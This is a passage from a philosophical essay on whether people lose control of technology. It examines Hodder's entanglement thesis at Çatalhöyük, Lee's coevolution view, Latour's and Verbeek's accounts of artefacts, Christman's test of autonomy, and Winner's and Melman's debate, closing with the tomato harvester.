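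The villagers tried one remedy after another, and each required other things. They propped up the walls with large wooden posts, which required large trees. They plastered the walls repeatedly, with up to 450 thin coats on one wall, which required a special clay from beneath the topsoil, cattle shoulder blades to spread it and river pebbles to polish it. They also built their houses against each other, so that each wall supported the next. Hodder told Stanford News that this seems to be why the settlement became so dense.

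Later, large trees disappeared from the area, and the villagers began using thicker walls, bigger bricks and sandier clay, which moved less. But the sandier clay came from farther away. Earlier builders had laid wet clay directly on the wall, whereas people now made bricks in moulds elsewhere and carried them to the site, which took more planning. In the last phase they added internal buttresses.

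The digging may also have changed the landscape. Hodder suggests that the clay pits filled with water and helped a vigorous reed to spread. The villagers used the reed for roofing, but it lowered the water table and crowded out other plants, perhaps including the trees that had supplied the posts. Since they got an important part of their food from the wetland, they had to keep cutting the reeds back. They also had to take their sheep farther to graze, so they were working harder just to live as they had before.

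Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Excavators can count coats of plaster and measure the sand in a brick, but the link from clay pits to reeds to missing trees is conjecture. Hodder hedges it with "may" and "perhaps" in his article, although he states much of the story as fact in his interview. Without that link, the case still shows that a wall needed more and more work, but not that the villagers had used up their own alternatives.

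Hodder gives several reasons why people stay in such a position. They have invested labour and time, they have settled into routines and yearly schedules, they benefit from what the arrangement supplies, and ownership gives them obligations to each other. He gives no figures, but an invented example shows how these reasons combine. Suppose a household spends 20 days a year on repairs and could resettle, on ground where walls need no repair, with 100 days' work. The move would save as much labour as it took within five years, but this year a repair is quicker than a move, so the household stays. A generation later, repairs take 40 days a year, but the household also has fields, a flock and neighbours whose walls lean on its own. Resettling would now take 400 days' work, which would take ten years to recover, so moving is less attractive even though repairs take twice as long.

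Hodder thinks the domestication of cereals is perhaps the best example. Wild wheat scatters its own seed because the part of the ear that holds the grains breaks when they ripen. Early farmers came to grow plants in which that part was tough, so the grain stayed on the ear until harvest. These plants produced more food from the same land, but they could no longer reproduce without human help. People who relied on them had to clear land, plant, weed, harvest, winnow and grind every year, and make the tools for those jobs.

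### A cotton T-shirt

In *The directionality of human evolution*, Hodder applies the same analysis to modern goods. The first people to spin wool in the Middle East, in about 7500–7000 BC, weighted their wooden sticks with small whorls of clay or stone. They could find all the materials nearby and replace them easily. Cotton spinning in the 1780s needed a factory with a water wheel, and people now buy about two billion T-shirts a year from a global industry.

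People depend on cotton T-shirts because they want affordable clothes. Cotton depends on suitable soil and climate, as well as machines to clean, spin and weave it. The crop and the machines depend on labour in the field and the factory. To organise that labour, people have come to depend on other people, including, for a long period, enslaved people in the Americas. Hodder writes that anyone who wants affordable cotton T-shirts gets "locked into" trade deals, long-distance transport and the search for low-paid workers. A buyer can easily give up any one shirt, but would find it much harder to get cheap clothes that don't depend on some arrangement of this kind.

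### Losing options without losing command

Hodder's claim is different from the claim that technology steers itself. The villagers chose each repair for a good reason, and most repairs worked, at least for a while. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a household that kept its roof up year after year was in control of its house, but there were fewer and fewer other ways of life it could realistically take up.

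The same is true of farm machinery, another of Hodder's examples. The earliest sickles were flint blades in a handle, and their users could easily mend or replace them. A modern combine harvester often costs $400,000 and has more than 17,000 parts. Its driver may control it very well and harvest far more grain in a day than anyone could with a sickle. But a farmer who has borrowed to buy one, and sells grain at prices based on everyone having one, can't go back to the sickle.

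Hodder's account of entrapment doesn't require things to have purposes. He says that inert things cannot care about anything, and he calls the environment "blind in its workings". He also writes of wheat domesticating people, which can suggest otherwise, but his account doesn't depend on that metaphor.

He comes closer to Ellul when he turns to history as a whole. He argues that the human use of things has grown in amount and complexity over the long run, and that the usual explanations fail. The idea of progress is circular, because it explains an outcome by a drive towards that outcome. Biological evolution adapts organisms to local conditions but has no agreed overall direction. In his view the growth comes from things themselves, because each thing needs others and each repair brings in more of them. He therefore warns, in Rorotoko's *Where Are We Heading?* (2019), that technological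 solutions to global warming and inequality will produce yet more entanglement, entrapment and inequality. He told Stanford News that he supports cheaper renewable energy, but pointed out that experts now worry about how to dispose of the toxic materials in solar panels.

The evidence for a general direction is weaker than the evidence from the walls. Hodder relies partly on the historian Ian Morris, who charted the growth of energy use from 11,000 BC to AD 1 in the five most intensive agricultural zones, where one would expect growth. Hodder concedes that the charts leave out many parts of the world and hide local booms and busts.

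A group of archaeologists discussed Ian Hodder's book *Entangled* (2012) with him in Berlin in December 2013. In *Entangled Discussions* (2014), Pollock, Bernbeck and colleagues accept his claim that nobody can predict which things people will become entangled with. Their main complaint is that, in his account, unintended consequences always lead to more entanglement. They call this reductionist and suspect that it projects the modern belief in endless growth onto the past. They doubt that a medieval town such as Cairo was more entangled than a Babylonian city such as Ur, and nobody knows how to measure the difference. One participant went further and argued that hunter-gatherers may be as entangled as modern Californians, but more with each other and less with objects.

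This objection is serious because, without a measure, no evidence could refute the claim that entanglement always increases. Hodder can count whatever replaces an abandoned thing as new entanglement. When the group asked whether his theory applied everywhere, he answered with a definite yes. His claim that upkeep makes leaving harder doesn't need to be so general. It can be true in some places and not in others, and archaeologists can look for the difference.

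### Who does the upkeep

The person who benefits from a thing need not be the one who looks after it. Hodder's 2014 article *Power, politics and entanglement* argues that elites can use and manipulate people's entrapment in things. Everyone else is caught both in power relations with other people and in the daily work that things require.

In *The symmetries and asymmetries of human–thing relations* (2017), a dialogue by email, Hodder and Gavin Lucas, an archaeologist at the University of Iceland, work out how this could happen. Lucas imagines two equals, one of whom acquires a knife. The owner now has the chore of keeping it sharp, but he can also threaten the other person with it and make her spend her time producing whetstones. She then works to maintain a thing that does nothing for her and keeps him in power. In more peaceful cases, a rich homeowner pays people to clean and repair his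 house, and a landowner lets tenants look after the land and takes a share of what it yields.

Rich people own more things than poor people, so they ought to be more tied down by them, yet they seem to be less so. Lucas's explanation is that they have passed the care of their things to others. Hodder adopted this idea, saying in his own terms that some people do most of the dependence and others do most of the dependency. He added that passing on the work tends to increase the number of things. A potter who hires someone to make his pots has to earn enough to pay the wage, so he may buy a truck, a mixing machine and a better kiln.

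Hodder and Lucas disagreed about whether elites are freer. Lucas thinks they are as entangled as anyone and have merely delegated the upkeep. Hodder accepts that but argues that they can leave more easily. His example is the bankers who kept their fortunes after the 2008 crash, while low-income households were left with debt. Their colleague Stephen Mrozowski replied that wealth can tie people down too. A rich Syrian whose money was in property in Aleppo could not take it with him when war came, while a poor one had less to lose. He also mentioned unemployed workers in Youngstown, Ohio, who said their families were a major reason they hadn't moved away to find jobs. Hodder and Lucas agreed that their view had been too simple. Wealth makes leaving easier if its owner can turn it into cash, but even then she may have reasons to stay that are unrelated to money.

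Pollock and colleagues think that Hodder neglects relations between people. In their view, such relations lie behind every dependence on a thing, and capitalism makes entanglement seem irreversible. Hodder's villagers had no capitalism and still had to keep up their walls, so capitalism can't be the whole explanation. But Pollock and colleagues are right that the T-shirt case is hard to explain without it. A cotton mill's need for workers doesn't explain why those workers are poorly paid.

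### Walking away

Lucas also argued that things depend on people more than people depend on them. A hammer would not exist without people, whereas people need a hammer only to make life easier, and for some jobs a rock will do. Breeders have produced bulldogs and chihuahuas that often need a caesarean to give birth. If people abandoned these breeds, the breeds would die out but people would carry on. Archaeologists study many things that people gave up, such as chambered tombs. Lucas even wondered whether having more things makes it easier to give up any one of them.

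Hodder answered that a substitute needs looking after as well. He also thought that some arrangements, such as driving on the left in Britain, would be very hard to replace, and he concluded, "So humans cannot escape."

Each of them is right about a different question. People can give up almost any single thing, but they have never been able to live without things altogether. We can't learn much about control from either fact. The interesting cases lie in between, where people want to leave a whole arrangement, such as building in clay or travelling by car. In about 6000 BC, for example, the settlement at Çatalhöyük shifted to a new mound across the river, but the people there still had the problem of supporting clay walls and went on strengthening them with internal buttresses.

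Hodder and Lucas concluded that greater entanglement is harder to reverse. Konrad Antczak, another of their commentators, objected that modern consumers readily take up smartphones and drop them again. He proposed that greater entanglement increases the consequences of leaving, which need not prevent anyone from leaving. Hodder and Lucas replied that a discarded phone still needs care as rubbish. This is true, but the person who looks after the landfill is seldom the person who threw away the phone, so the reply supports Lucas's point about passing on the work better than it supports the claim about reversal. Hodder and Lucas also disagreed with each other about whether history shows growing irreversibility. They thought that more entanglement might both give people more resources to change course and tie more of their lives to the present course.

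Pollock and colleagues had already offered Hodder examples of people who at least partly escaped such dependence. In the city-state of Umma in southern Mesopotamia, around 2100–2000 BC, people seem to have steadily left the cities for a more mobile life, away from the state's demands. In the 1920s and 1930s, Anishnabeg employees of a lumber company in Michigan hunted and canned their own food to avoid depending on the company's store. At Tol-e Bashi, a small Neolithic site in Iran, excavators found very few durable objects, which Pollock and Bernbeck had earlier interpreted as a refusal to live among many things.

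The last example is weak, because poor people also leave few durable objects behind. The Michigan case is better, since it shows people seeing the trap in advance and giving something up to avoid it. The group also makes the good general point that people who abandon a settled life leave little for archaeologists to find, so the record overstates how many stayed. The same gap makes it hard to show how many left.

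Hodder told the group that he used "entanglement" and "entrapment" interchangeably. The group suggested keeping "entrapment" for a state that people can no longer reverse without more or less complete collapse. This would be an improvement, because it allows someone to be entangled without being trapped. But the definition is very strict. A household that could leave only by losing its home and livelihood would not count as trapped if the village carried on without it.

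The group also called Hodder's pessimism fatalistic and warned that a theory that offers no way out could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A gloomy theory may still be true, but people who believe that every attempt to escape will leave them more trapped have less reason to try. Hodder has since sounded more hopeful. He told Stanford News that minimalism, or living with fewer possessions, was a step in the right direction, and that people should look for social, economic and political ways to slow their accumulation of things.

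### Whether "trapped" is the right word

Hodder also says that dependence on things has brought longer lives and less disease. Many people could not easily give up their cars, fridges and hospitals but have no wish to do so, so it sounds odd to call them trapped.

Giving up something can be hard because a person would lose a good life or because her alternatives have got worse. "Trapped" fits the second case much better than the first. A violinist who has practised for twenty years would lose a great deal by giving up music, but few people would say that the violin had trapped her. A commuter whose bus company has withdrawn its service may like her car no more than before but be less able to do without it.

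Both reasons may have applied at Çatalhöyük. The villagers used to cook with heated clay balls, which somebody had to keep moving between the fire and the food. When the settlement was most crowded, they changed to thin-walled pots that a cook could leave on the fire while doing something else. The sandier clay that people were already fetching for bricks may have made these pots easier to produce, so the trouble with the walls may have led to a gain. If digging clay also destroyed their trees, it took away a choice as well.

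It is harder to tell what the villagers themselves preferred. They rebuilt some houses on the same spot up to six times and abandoned others after two rebuildings or fewer. Studies so far have found no difference between the occupants of long-lived houses and their neighbours in health or in storage space, a possible sign of wealth. Hodder thinks that the long-lived households were better at keeping up a history, by burying their dead under the floor and handing down human and animal skulls. They may have valued that history enough to do the extra work, or they may have felt unable to abandon it, and the physical remains are consistent with both. Because the studies compare neighbours, they also can't show whether the villagers as a whole would have been better off somewhere else.

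A person can be content with an arrangement that she couldn't leave. The philosopher John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a locked room while asleep and wakes to find somebody he longs to see. He is glad to stay, but he isn't free to go. Chin and colleagues say that a controller must be able to reset her goals when circumstances change. People with no affordable alternative fail that test even if they are happy, and they will notice only if they come to want something else. So a contented car owner may have less control than she thinks, although she has lost nothing she currently wants.

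One person's contentment with a system doesn't show whether others in it are trapped. Someone who likes cheap T-shirts may be glad that the cotton industry exists and would gain little by leaving it, but the worker who tends the spinning machine may need the wage and have no other job within reach.

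## The view that control was always shared with technology

In Ellul's account people lose the power to direct technology, and in Hodder's they lose the chance to walk away from it. But some writers doubt that people ever had sole control of technology to lose. The Berkeley computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee argues that technology evolves together with its users, and that engineers merely supply the mutations. The French sociologist Bruno Latour and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argue that people and artefacts have always acted together. On either view, living inside socio-technical systems may change human control, but it can't have ended people's sole control, because they never had it.

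### Lee: engineers as sources of mutation

Lee worked on software for about forty years before he turned to philosophical questions about it. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), he recalls that for most of that time he saw his programs as purely the result of his own decisions. He now compares this to taking credit for a bag of groceries because he had driven it home from the supermarket. He calls his old belief "digital creationism", the idea that every aspect of a technology comes from somebody's deliberate choice.

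Lee offers an alternative account modelled on Darwin. A programmer starts from existing languages, libraries and programs, and looks up answers on search engines and message boards. Lee thinks these tools affect the result more than all the programmer's deliberate decisions do. The programmer makes a small change to what was inherited, like a mutation, and the surrounding culture then affects the product's success at least as much as its design does. Lee cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote of fishing boats in Brittany that "Every boat is copied from another boat." A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. In this sense the sea shapes the boats, and Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

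Like Donges and colleagues, Lee speaks of coevolution. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook. Rorotoko's *The Coevolution*, a summary of Lee's 2020 book, goes further and compares digital technology with a new form of life. Lee points out that Wikipedia began on one server in 2001 and now runs on hundreds, and that people copy software much as organisms reproduce. He adds that he does not mean to give machines rights or agency. The argument about control doesn't depend on this comparison, since boats evolve in Alain's sense without being alive.

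Lee thinks privacy laws have done little to protect privacy because they assume that changing what companies and engineers do is enough. He would direct laws at users as well, for instance by educating them. One of his examples is Pokémon GO, a phone game whose players walk around to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses pay the game's maker, Niantic, to place creatures nearby to attract customers, yet Niantic says the game contains no advertising. Players who knew about the payments might understand that statement differently. Lee doubts that bans on particular technologies would work, and he thinks breaking up monopolies could make matters worse by speeding up the mutations. In his view, governments can at best nudge the process with incentives and penalties.

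In *Homo ex machina*, a German review of Lee's work, Kubes (2024) reads him as a cautious optimist who sees the digital extension of the mind as a continuation of evolution. Lee himself warns readers of his essay that they may find his answer disturbing.

Lee's claim that tools matter more than all deliberate decisions is the judgement of an experienced engineer, and he offers no way to measure it. In *The Coevolution of Humans and Machines* (2020), he also makes the more modest claim that natural selection plays at least as big a role as top-down design, which leaves room for a good deal of design.

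### Whether people can lose control they never had

Lee's essay ends by answering the question in its title. He writes that we are not losing control, because "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have."

The argument works only if "control" means the same thing throughout. Lee has good evidence that nobody ever had complete command over the course of technology. But people who worry about losing control usually mean that they have less influence than before, and a person can lose influence without ever having had complete command.

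For example, suppose a woman owns one of eleven flats in a building, and the owners settle everything by majority vote. Her vote decides a question only when the other ten owners split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, that happens about one time in four. The building then merges with its neighbours into an association of 1,001 owners, and the chance that the others split evenly falls to about one in forty. She never had sole control of the building, but she has lost about nine-tenths of her influence.

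Lee's advice presupposes such degrees of influence. He says that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. But a ship's officer who reliably steers a supertanker onto her chosen course with small rudder movements controls it by Chin and colleagues' definition. Lee therefore denies that people have total command, but grants them something that others would call control. Elsewhere in the essay he asks how a human whom a machine effectively controls could restrain an autonomous weapon, a question that makes sense only if people can have more or less control.

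Evolution doesn't rule out control either. Dog breeders don't design mutations, but they got the dogs they wanted by choosing which animals had puppies. The sea sank leaky boats, so Breton fishermen who copied the surviving boats got the watertight ones they wanted, even though nobody planned the result. Social media is different, because the posts and features that spread fastest are not always the ones users would choose on reflection. A software company can also select on purpose, as a breeder does, by testing two versions of a page on different users and keeping the one they stay on longer.

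Lee asks who "we" are but never settles on an answer. He dismisses as absurd the idea that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything, and mentions engineers, investors and politicians as other candidates. His view that control was always shared with technology is most plausible for humanity as a whole. It barely addresses the case of a user who had some say over what she read last year and has less now.

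### Latour: work handed over to things

Latour studies single artefacts instead of the whole course of technology. To find out what a thing does, he imagines what people would have to do without it. Latour (1992) tries this on a door in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*. Without a door, anybody who wanted to enter a building would have to break through the wall and then rebuild it. Hinges reduce that labour to a gentle push. Latour calls this change from a large effort to a small one delegation, because the carpenter has passed the work on to the hinges.

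People leave doors open, so a building's managers can try to train every visitor, or they can pay a porter, who may fall asleep on the job. They can also fit a strong spring, but then the door slams. Regulars learn to go through quickly and keep their distance from each other, while newcomers get bloody noses. Latour uses the word "prescription" for the behaviour that a device imposes on its users. A hydraulic closer requires less skill, because it stores some energy from each person who opens the door and releases it slowly.

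A course text from the University of Twente retells Latour's example of the speed bump. A rule can appeal to drivers to slow down for other people's safety, while a bump gives them a different reason, to protect their car's suspension. A police officer could do the same job, but only while on duty, whereas the bump is always there. Cases like this are behind Latour's claim in *Technology is Society Made Durable* (1991) that social forces last because of artefacts.

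Another of his examples is the heavy weight that hotels used to attach to room keys so that guests would hand them in rather than carry them around. Keymolen (2018) updates the example in *Trust in the networked era*. Hotels have replaced the metal key with a keycard and, more recently, with a digital key on the guest's phone. Guests can keep either of these because the hotel can cancel the code. The weight worked by making the key annoying to keep, but cancelling a code works whatever the guest chooses.

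Artefacts don't fully determine what people do. Latour calls the behaviour that an artefact invites its "script", and the University of Twente text points out that users also have to go along with it. Latour once resisted his car's script by starting it without wearing his seat belt. He gave in after twenty seconds of the alarm, but was so irritated that he told his mechanics to disconnect the sensor. Engineers then introduced a belt that wraps itself around the driver when he closes the door. Latour concludes that he, the car, dozens of engineers and the police together make him behave well.

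Latour's examples show that people and artefacts divide the work, but not that artefacts share in control, at least in Chin and colleagues' sense. A controller in that sense has to set goals, and a speed bump doesn't set any. The council that installed it wanted slower traffic. Latour's list of those who make him buckle up also includes engineers and police officers, who had aims of their own. So delegation shows that a driver never had sole control of her car, but most of the others who share control with her are people.

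The German philosopher Martin Heidegger feared that technology was taking hold of how people relate to the world. Latour has dismissed him as too pessimistic, but Riis (2008), in *The Symmetry Between Bruno Latour and Martin Heidegger*, argues that Latour's account is much closer to Heidegger's than Latour admits. The speed bump shows why someone might think so. A driver who slows down to protect his suspension needn't think about pedestrians, and a town full of bumps might produce careful drivers who care less about other people. Latour would reply that the pedestrians are safer. Both could be true, and whether the change in drivers matters depends on whether a system harms people by altering their reasons and wishes.

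### Verbeek and the ultrasound scan

Verbeek addresses this question through the idea of mediation, which he takes from the American philosopher Don Ihde. Mediation is the way an artefact shapes what its user perceives, wants and does. A radio telescope, for example, detects radiation that no eye can see, so astronomers can't check its picture against an unaided view.

Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, applies the idea to pregnancy. Dutch clinics then offered every pregnant woman two routine scans. At ten to twelve weeks, staff dated the pregnancy and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome, partly from the thickness of the fetus's neck. At twenty weeks, when they could see more, they examined its whole body for defects. Dutch law still allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week.

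Verbeek denies that the ultrasound scan, which many couples enjoy as a first look at their child, is neutral. A fetus of eleven weeks, which he puts at about 8.5 centimetres long, appears on the screen at roughly the size of a newborn. It seems to float in space, as though it had already left its mother's body. Parents who learn its sex can start using its name. The staff's measurements also make it a possible patient, with a calculated risk of certain diseases. Verbeek went through this as a father, and a critical essay on his work, published in the online journal Public Discourse, quotes his remark that the scan had "reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves".

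Above all, the scan gives parents a decision to make. Suppose it puts a woman's risk of having a child with Down's syndrome at one in a thousand. Only a further test, amniocentesis, can tell her for certain, and Verbeek puts the risk that it will cause a miscarriage at about one in 250. If a thousand women with her result took the test, about four would miscarry from the test, and about one would learn that her child had Down's syndrome. Before clinics offered these tests, no couple had to weigh these two risks against each other.

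Parents can refuse a scan, and Verbeek lists several ways to limit it, such as using it only to find out the due date, or accepting an estimate of the risk but not the amniocentesis. But once a clinic offers the scan, parents can't avoid deciding, because not having it is also a choice. Where nearly everybody has one, other people may call that choice irresponsible. Even a couple who want only a due date will find it hard not to search the practitioner's face for bad news.

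By Chin and colleagues' definition, these parents have gained control, because they can find out something that earlier parents couldn't and act on it. But they did not ask for this control, and it makes them responsible for an outcome that earlier parents could attribute to fate. A gain in control can therefore be unwelcome, and a couple who don't want it can't give it up.

Verbeek's evidence about what parents do after the scan is thin. He writes that the twenty-week scan appears to have increased abortions of fetuses with less severe defects, such as a harelip, but his only source is a 2006 report in the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. He also says the pictures can discourage abortion by making parents feel attached to the fetus. His main claim doesn't depend on either effect, because parents face a new decision whatever they choose.

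Some legislators have relied on that feeling of attachment, assuming that seeing the fetus changes how a woman will act towards it. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that oblige a woman to have a scan and see the images before she can end a pregnancy. It argues that these laws force her to recognise the fetus as a being for whom she is responsible. Similar machines and images leave Dutch parents with a range of choices but are used to put pressure on these women. To judge how much control a person has over a decision mediated by a device, we also need to know who set the terms on which she uses it.

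### Whether changed wants are a loss

Verbeek's account conflicts with Winner's worry about reverse adaptation, which seems to assume that people's ends were their own until technology reshaped them. Verbeek's paper criticises Heidegger and another German philosopher, Jürgen Habermas, but his argument applies to Winner as well. He argues that people become who they are through their dealings with the world, rather than being formed beforehand. Nearly all of these dealings involve artefacts, so there is no unmediated self with which to compare the present one.

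He also thinks that some changes of this kind have been good. He takes an example from the philosopher Gerard de Vries. When surgeons began to use anaesthetics, critics condemned the practice on moral and theological grounds. Those critics would probably have said that society had slid down a slippery slope, but today nearly everyone would think it monstrous to operate without anaesthetics.

Verbeek thinks people should deliberately shape how technology influences them. He draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who found that the ancient Greeks and Romans treated their sexual passions as something to shape rather than deny or simply obey. In Verbeek's view, a person can be free while being influenced, because freedom consists in how she relates to the things that influence her. A couple who refuse a scan because they don't want to have to decide about their child's life are free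 in this sense. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021), a blog post on his ideas, likewise holds that everyone involved in designing or using a technology has some say in its moral significance.

The difficulty is that if every want has a technological history, having one can't count against any particular want. Suppose a girl's parents give her a violin, and she grows up to love music. A man downloads a gambling app, wins a little at first, and within a year thinks of almost nothing else. Both changed through using an artefact, and both now want something they did not want before. Most people would call the first change growth and suspect the second of being manipulation, but Verbeek's account, taken by itself, describes them in the same terms.

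Verbeek could answer that people should shape their mediated selves in desirable ways, and that the gambler has failed to. But the gambler has to judge what is desirable using wants that the app helped to form, and he may be satisfied. Verbeek also allows that older ethical theories, about virtue, duty or good consequences, can help people choose what to become. By those theories the gambling may well be wrong, but it would be just as wrong if the man had taken it up entirely by himself, so they don't account for the complaint that somebody did this to him.

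Winner also replies to the claim that there is nothing to compare with. We can say that a patient has become weaker by comparing her with how she was last month, even if we have never met a perfectly healthy person. Similarly, we can compare the gambler with how he was before he installed the app, although artefacts had already shaped him by then. This comparison shows that he has changed, but not which of the two selves he should prefer.

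### Christman's test

The American philosopher John Christman proposed a way to tell such cases apart, starting from a premise that Verbeek would accept. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) grants that no person is self-made and that nobody's will forms without outside influence. He argues that whether a want is still a person's own depends on how she would regard the process that gave it to her.

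Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's test in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she attended to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted it had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Mele reports that Christman later told him privately that the person must also be minimally rational in the present. This matters for habits because someone who didn't object while a habit was forming may since have lost the ability to think clearly about it.

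Suppose the gambler finds out that the company arranged his early wins to keep him playing. If he would have stopped had he noticed this at the time, then by this test his desire to gamble isn't his own. The violinist may learn that her parents bribed her to practise, and laugh about it. Other people deliberately produced both desires, but only the violinist can accept how they did it.

Christman later extended the test from desires to values, character traits and other states of mind in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele. In the version from his 2009 book, which Quante sets out in *Autonomous by Default* (2013), the test is whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if she engaged in sustained critical reflection on how she got it. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that the trait had no place in an acceptable story of her life. She needn't actually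 have reflected in this way.

The test separates cases that Chin and colleagues' definition treats alike. The commuter who stopped asking for nearby shops and now wants only a faster road might look back on how the suburb and the missing bus narrowed what she hoped for. If she concluded that she had simply given up, the new wish would not be fully hers, but it would be if she concluded that she had discovered she likes driving. Reverse adaptation would then be a loss for some people and not for others. The test also works across generations. Patients today never held the old objections to anaesthetics, but they can learn how surgeons and the public dropped those objections and be glad that they did.

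It also shows a weakness in one of Lee's arguments. He holds that users will give up their privacy even when companies explicitly tell them that they will abuse the information. But he also says that people don't read the small print where companies say this, and that they usually have to accept the terms or go away. Someone who clicks "accept" under those conditions hasn't attended to the process, so her click isn't evidence that she would accept it if she had.

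The most serious objection is that a system which shapes a person's wants may also shape the judgement she uses to review them. Christman reports this objection to his own kind of theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). The gambler might hear the whole story and not mind, because the app has also changed what he objects to. If a further judgement has to check that one, there is no obvious place to stop. Christman requires that nothing distort the reflection, but then someone has to say which influences distort it and which help. Artefacts can do either. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, cites the idea that technology and the built environment are part of the "scaffolding" people need to live autonomously.

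We can sometimes recognise a distorting influence without knowing what a person's true self wants, for example when the influence depends on concealment. A speed bump slows drivers even if they know exactly why the council installed it, and the weighted hotel key worked even on guests who understood the trick. But if a company's way of producing a desire would stop working once users knew about it, that is a good reason to think they would reject it. This is only a partial answer, because a strong enough habit can survive full disclosure, as it does in people who keep smoking despite the warnings on cigarette packets.

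Quante objects that "alienation" is ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, the kind that leaves a person with no settled sense of herself, then a gambler who is merely ashamed of his habit passes the test, but if any unease counts, hardly anyone's desires are their own. Killmister's *The Woody Allen Puzzle* complicates the test further with the idea of "authentic alienation", which suggests that a person may feel estranged from a motive that is still her own. The test therefore gives clear answers only in extreme cases, and the commuter, who may miss the shops a little and be fond of her car, is probably not one of them.

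Other critics think a test of how wants arise is too lenient, however "alienation" is defined. A person might reflect carefully, with nobody deceiving her, and choose a life in which others severely limit her choices. She would still be autonomous by Christman's test. Some philosophers therefore add conditions on what an autonomous person may want or the circumstances in which she lives. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry replies that such conditions risk reserving autonomy for people whose way of life the theorist approves of.

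A person can apply the test only if she knows how her desire came about. The violinist can ask her parents, but the gambler can't find out from his phone which versions of the app the company tried on him or why it kept the one he uses, and the company has little reason to tell him.

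## The view that control passes from some people to others

Seymour Melman, the economist whose objection Winner largely conceded, distrusted theories in which people are the captives of their weapons. Winner quotes him from *Pentagon Capitalism*, a book on the American military economy: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman's reason was partly practical. People know where to apply pressure once they have identified the top decision-makers and how they keep control, but they have nobody to argue with if they believe that a Frankenstein's monster of a weapons system controls humanity.

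The remark also has testable implications. If people are captives only of other people, then wherever one group has lost control of a technology, another should have gained it. Changing the arrangement between the groups should also change the result, even if the machines stay the same. Hodder came close to this view when he argued that elites leave the upkeep of things to others, but he still thought everyone was entangled. On Melman's view, the entanglement matters much less than who is in charge of it.

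### Whether a new ruling group would do the same

Marxists give the objection a more general form. Winner had argued that people change their goals to suit the requirements of large technical systems. He reports the Marxist reply that the real explanation is the dominance of the ruling class. On this view, privileged people adjust policies, and even what a society appears to need, to match their own interests, and they do it so skilfully that the arrangement looks necessary. One of Winner's examples is the supposed need for an ever larger supply of electricity, and on the Marxist reading people should ask who will own the power stations built to meet it.

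Winner answers that owners matter less than this suggests. Modern societies depend on large systems for needs such as power, water and transport, and a government that refuses to support them risks anything from bad service to social chaos. Whoever is in charge will therefore take roughly the same steps to maintain and extend these systems, whatever their class or aims. Winner doesn't deny that classes conflict, but offers his theory as a supplement that explains why people with different motives end up with similar policies.

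His test case is the Soviet Union, where the owners did change. In *State and Revolution*, written on the eve of the October Revolution, Lenin claimed armed workers could take over control of production within twenty-four hours of overthrowing the capitalists. He thought capitalism had simplified accounting and supervision until anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could manage them, so workers would take turns doing this work. But he agreed with Friedrich Engels that no factory, railway or ship can run without some subordination. Lenin's plan kept the engineers in their posts, and he was confident they would obey the workers as they had obeyed the capitalists. In 1918 he urged the new state to study and adapt the Taylor system, an American method of analysing workers' movements and prescribing the most efficient ones, although he saw "refined brutality" in it as well as science.

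Lenin expected the same factories to greatly increase output and to transfer a great deal of control to the workers. Winner asks what would happen if the workers preferred to work less efficiently, a conflict that Lenin did not foresee. Lenin also expected technical progress to end the division of labour, whereas Winner thinks nearly all twentieth-century experience points towards more specialised jobs and more levels of authority. Writing in the 1970s, Winner judged the Soviet Union a remarkable success at growth and military security and a miserable failure at abolishing classes and giving workers control. The first judgement looks weaker now, since the Soviet economy stagnated and the state collapsed in 1991, but few people would dispute the second.

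The Soviet case counts against the view that a change of ownership is enough to give workers control. It gives weaker support to Winner's own theory. Party officials and managers largely controlled the factories, so the workers were still captives of other men, as Melman would have expected. Winner himself mentions the leaders' personalities, factional conflict, war and economic crisis as further causes, and says that it would be absurd to blame technology alone. Because all of these were present in one country, the case can't show how much each contributed. Lenin also chose the Taylor system, which promised high output and left workers little discretion, when he could have organised workshops in other ways.

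### The tomato harvester

Smaller cases make it easier to see who gained and who lost. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, describes the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California worked on from the late 1940s. Farmworkers used to go through a field three or four times, picking only the ripe tomatoes each time. The machine goes through once, cutting the plants, shaking the fruit loose and dropping it into containers that hold up to 25 tons. The newest models of the time also sorted the fruit electronically. Ordinary tomatoes did not suit such rough treatment, so plant breeders developed sturdier, less tasty varieties.

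Studies in California estimated that the harvester saved about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but each machine cost more than $50,000. A grower would have to harvest about 7,000 to 10,000 tons to recover that cost. This calculation is rough, because the studies may already have subtracted the cost of the machine from the saving. It still shows why the harvester suited large farms, which could spread the price over many more tons each year.

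The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry. The large growers gained, while the pickers, most of the small growers and people who liked the taste of the old tomatoes lost out.

William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. Winner attributes the concentration to agricultural research at American public universities, which for decades had tended to favour large farm businesses, so that some people were bound to do better than others before anyone had designed a machine. Lawyers for a group that included farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on research that helped a handful of private interests.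 The university replied that accepting the charge would mean giving up all research with any possible practical use. But the complaint was about whose problems the researchers chose to work on, and developing a cheap machine for small farms would also have been practical research.

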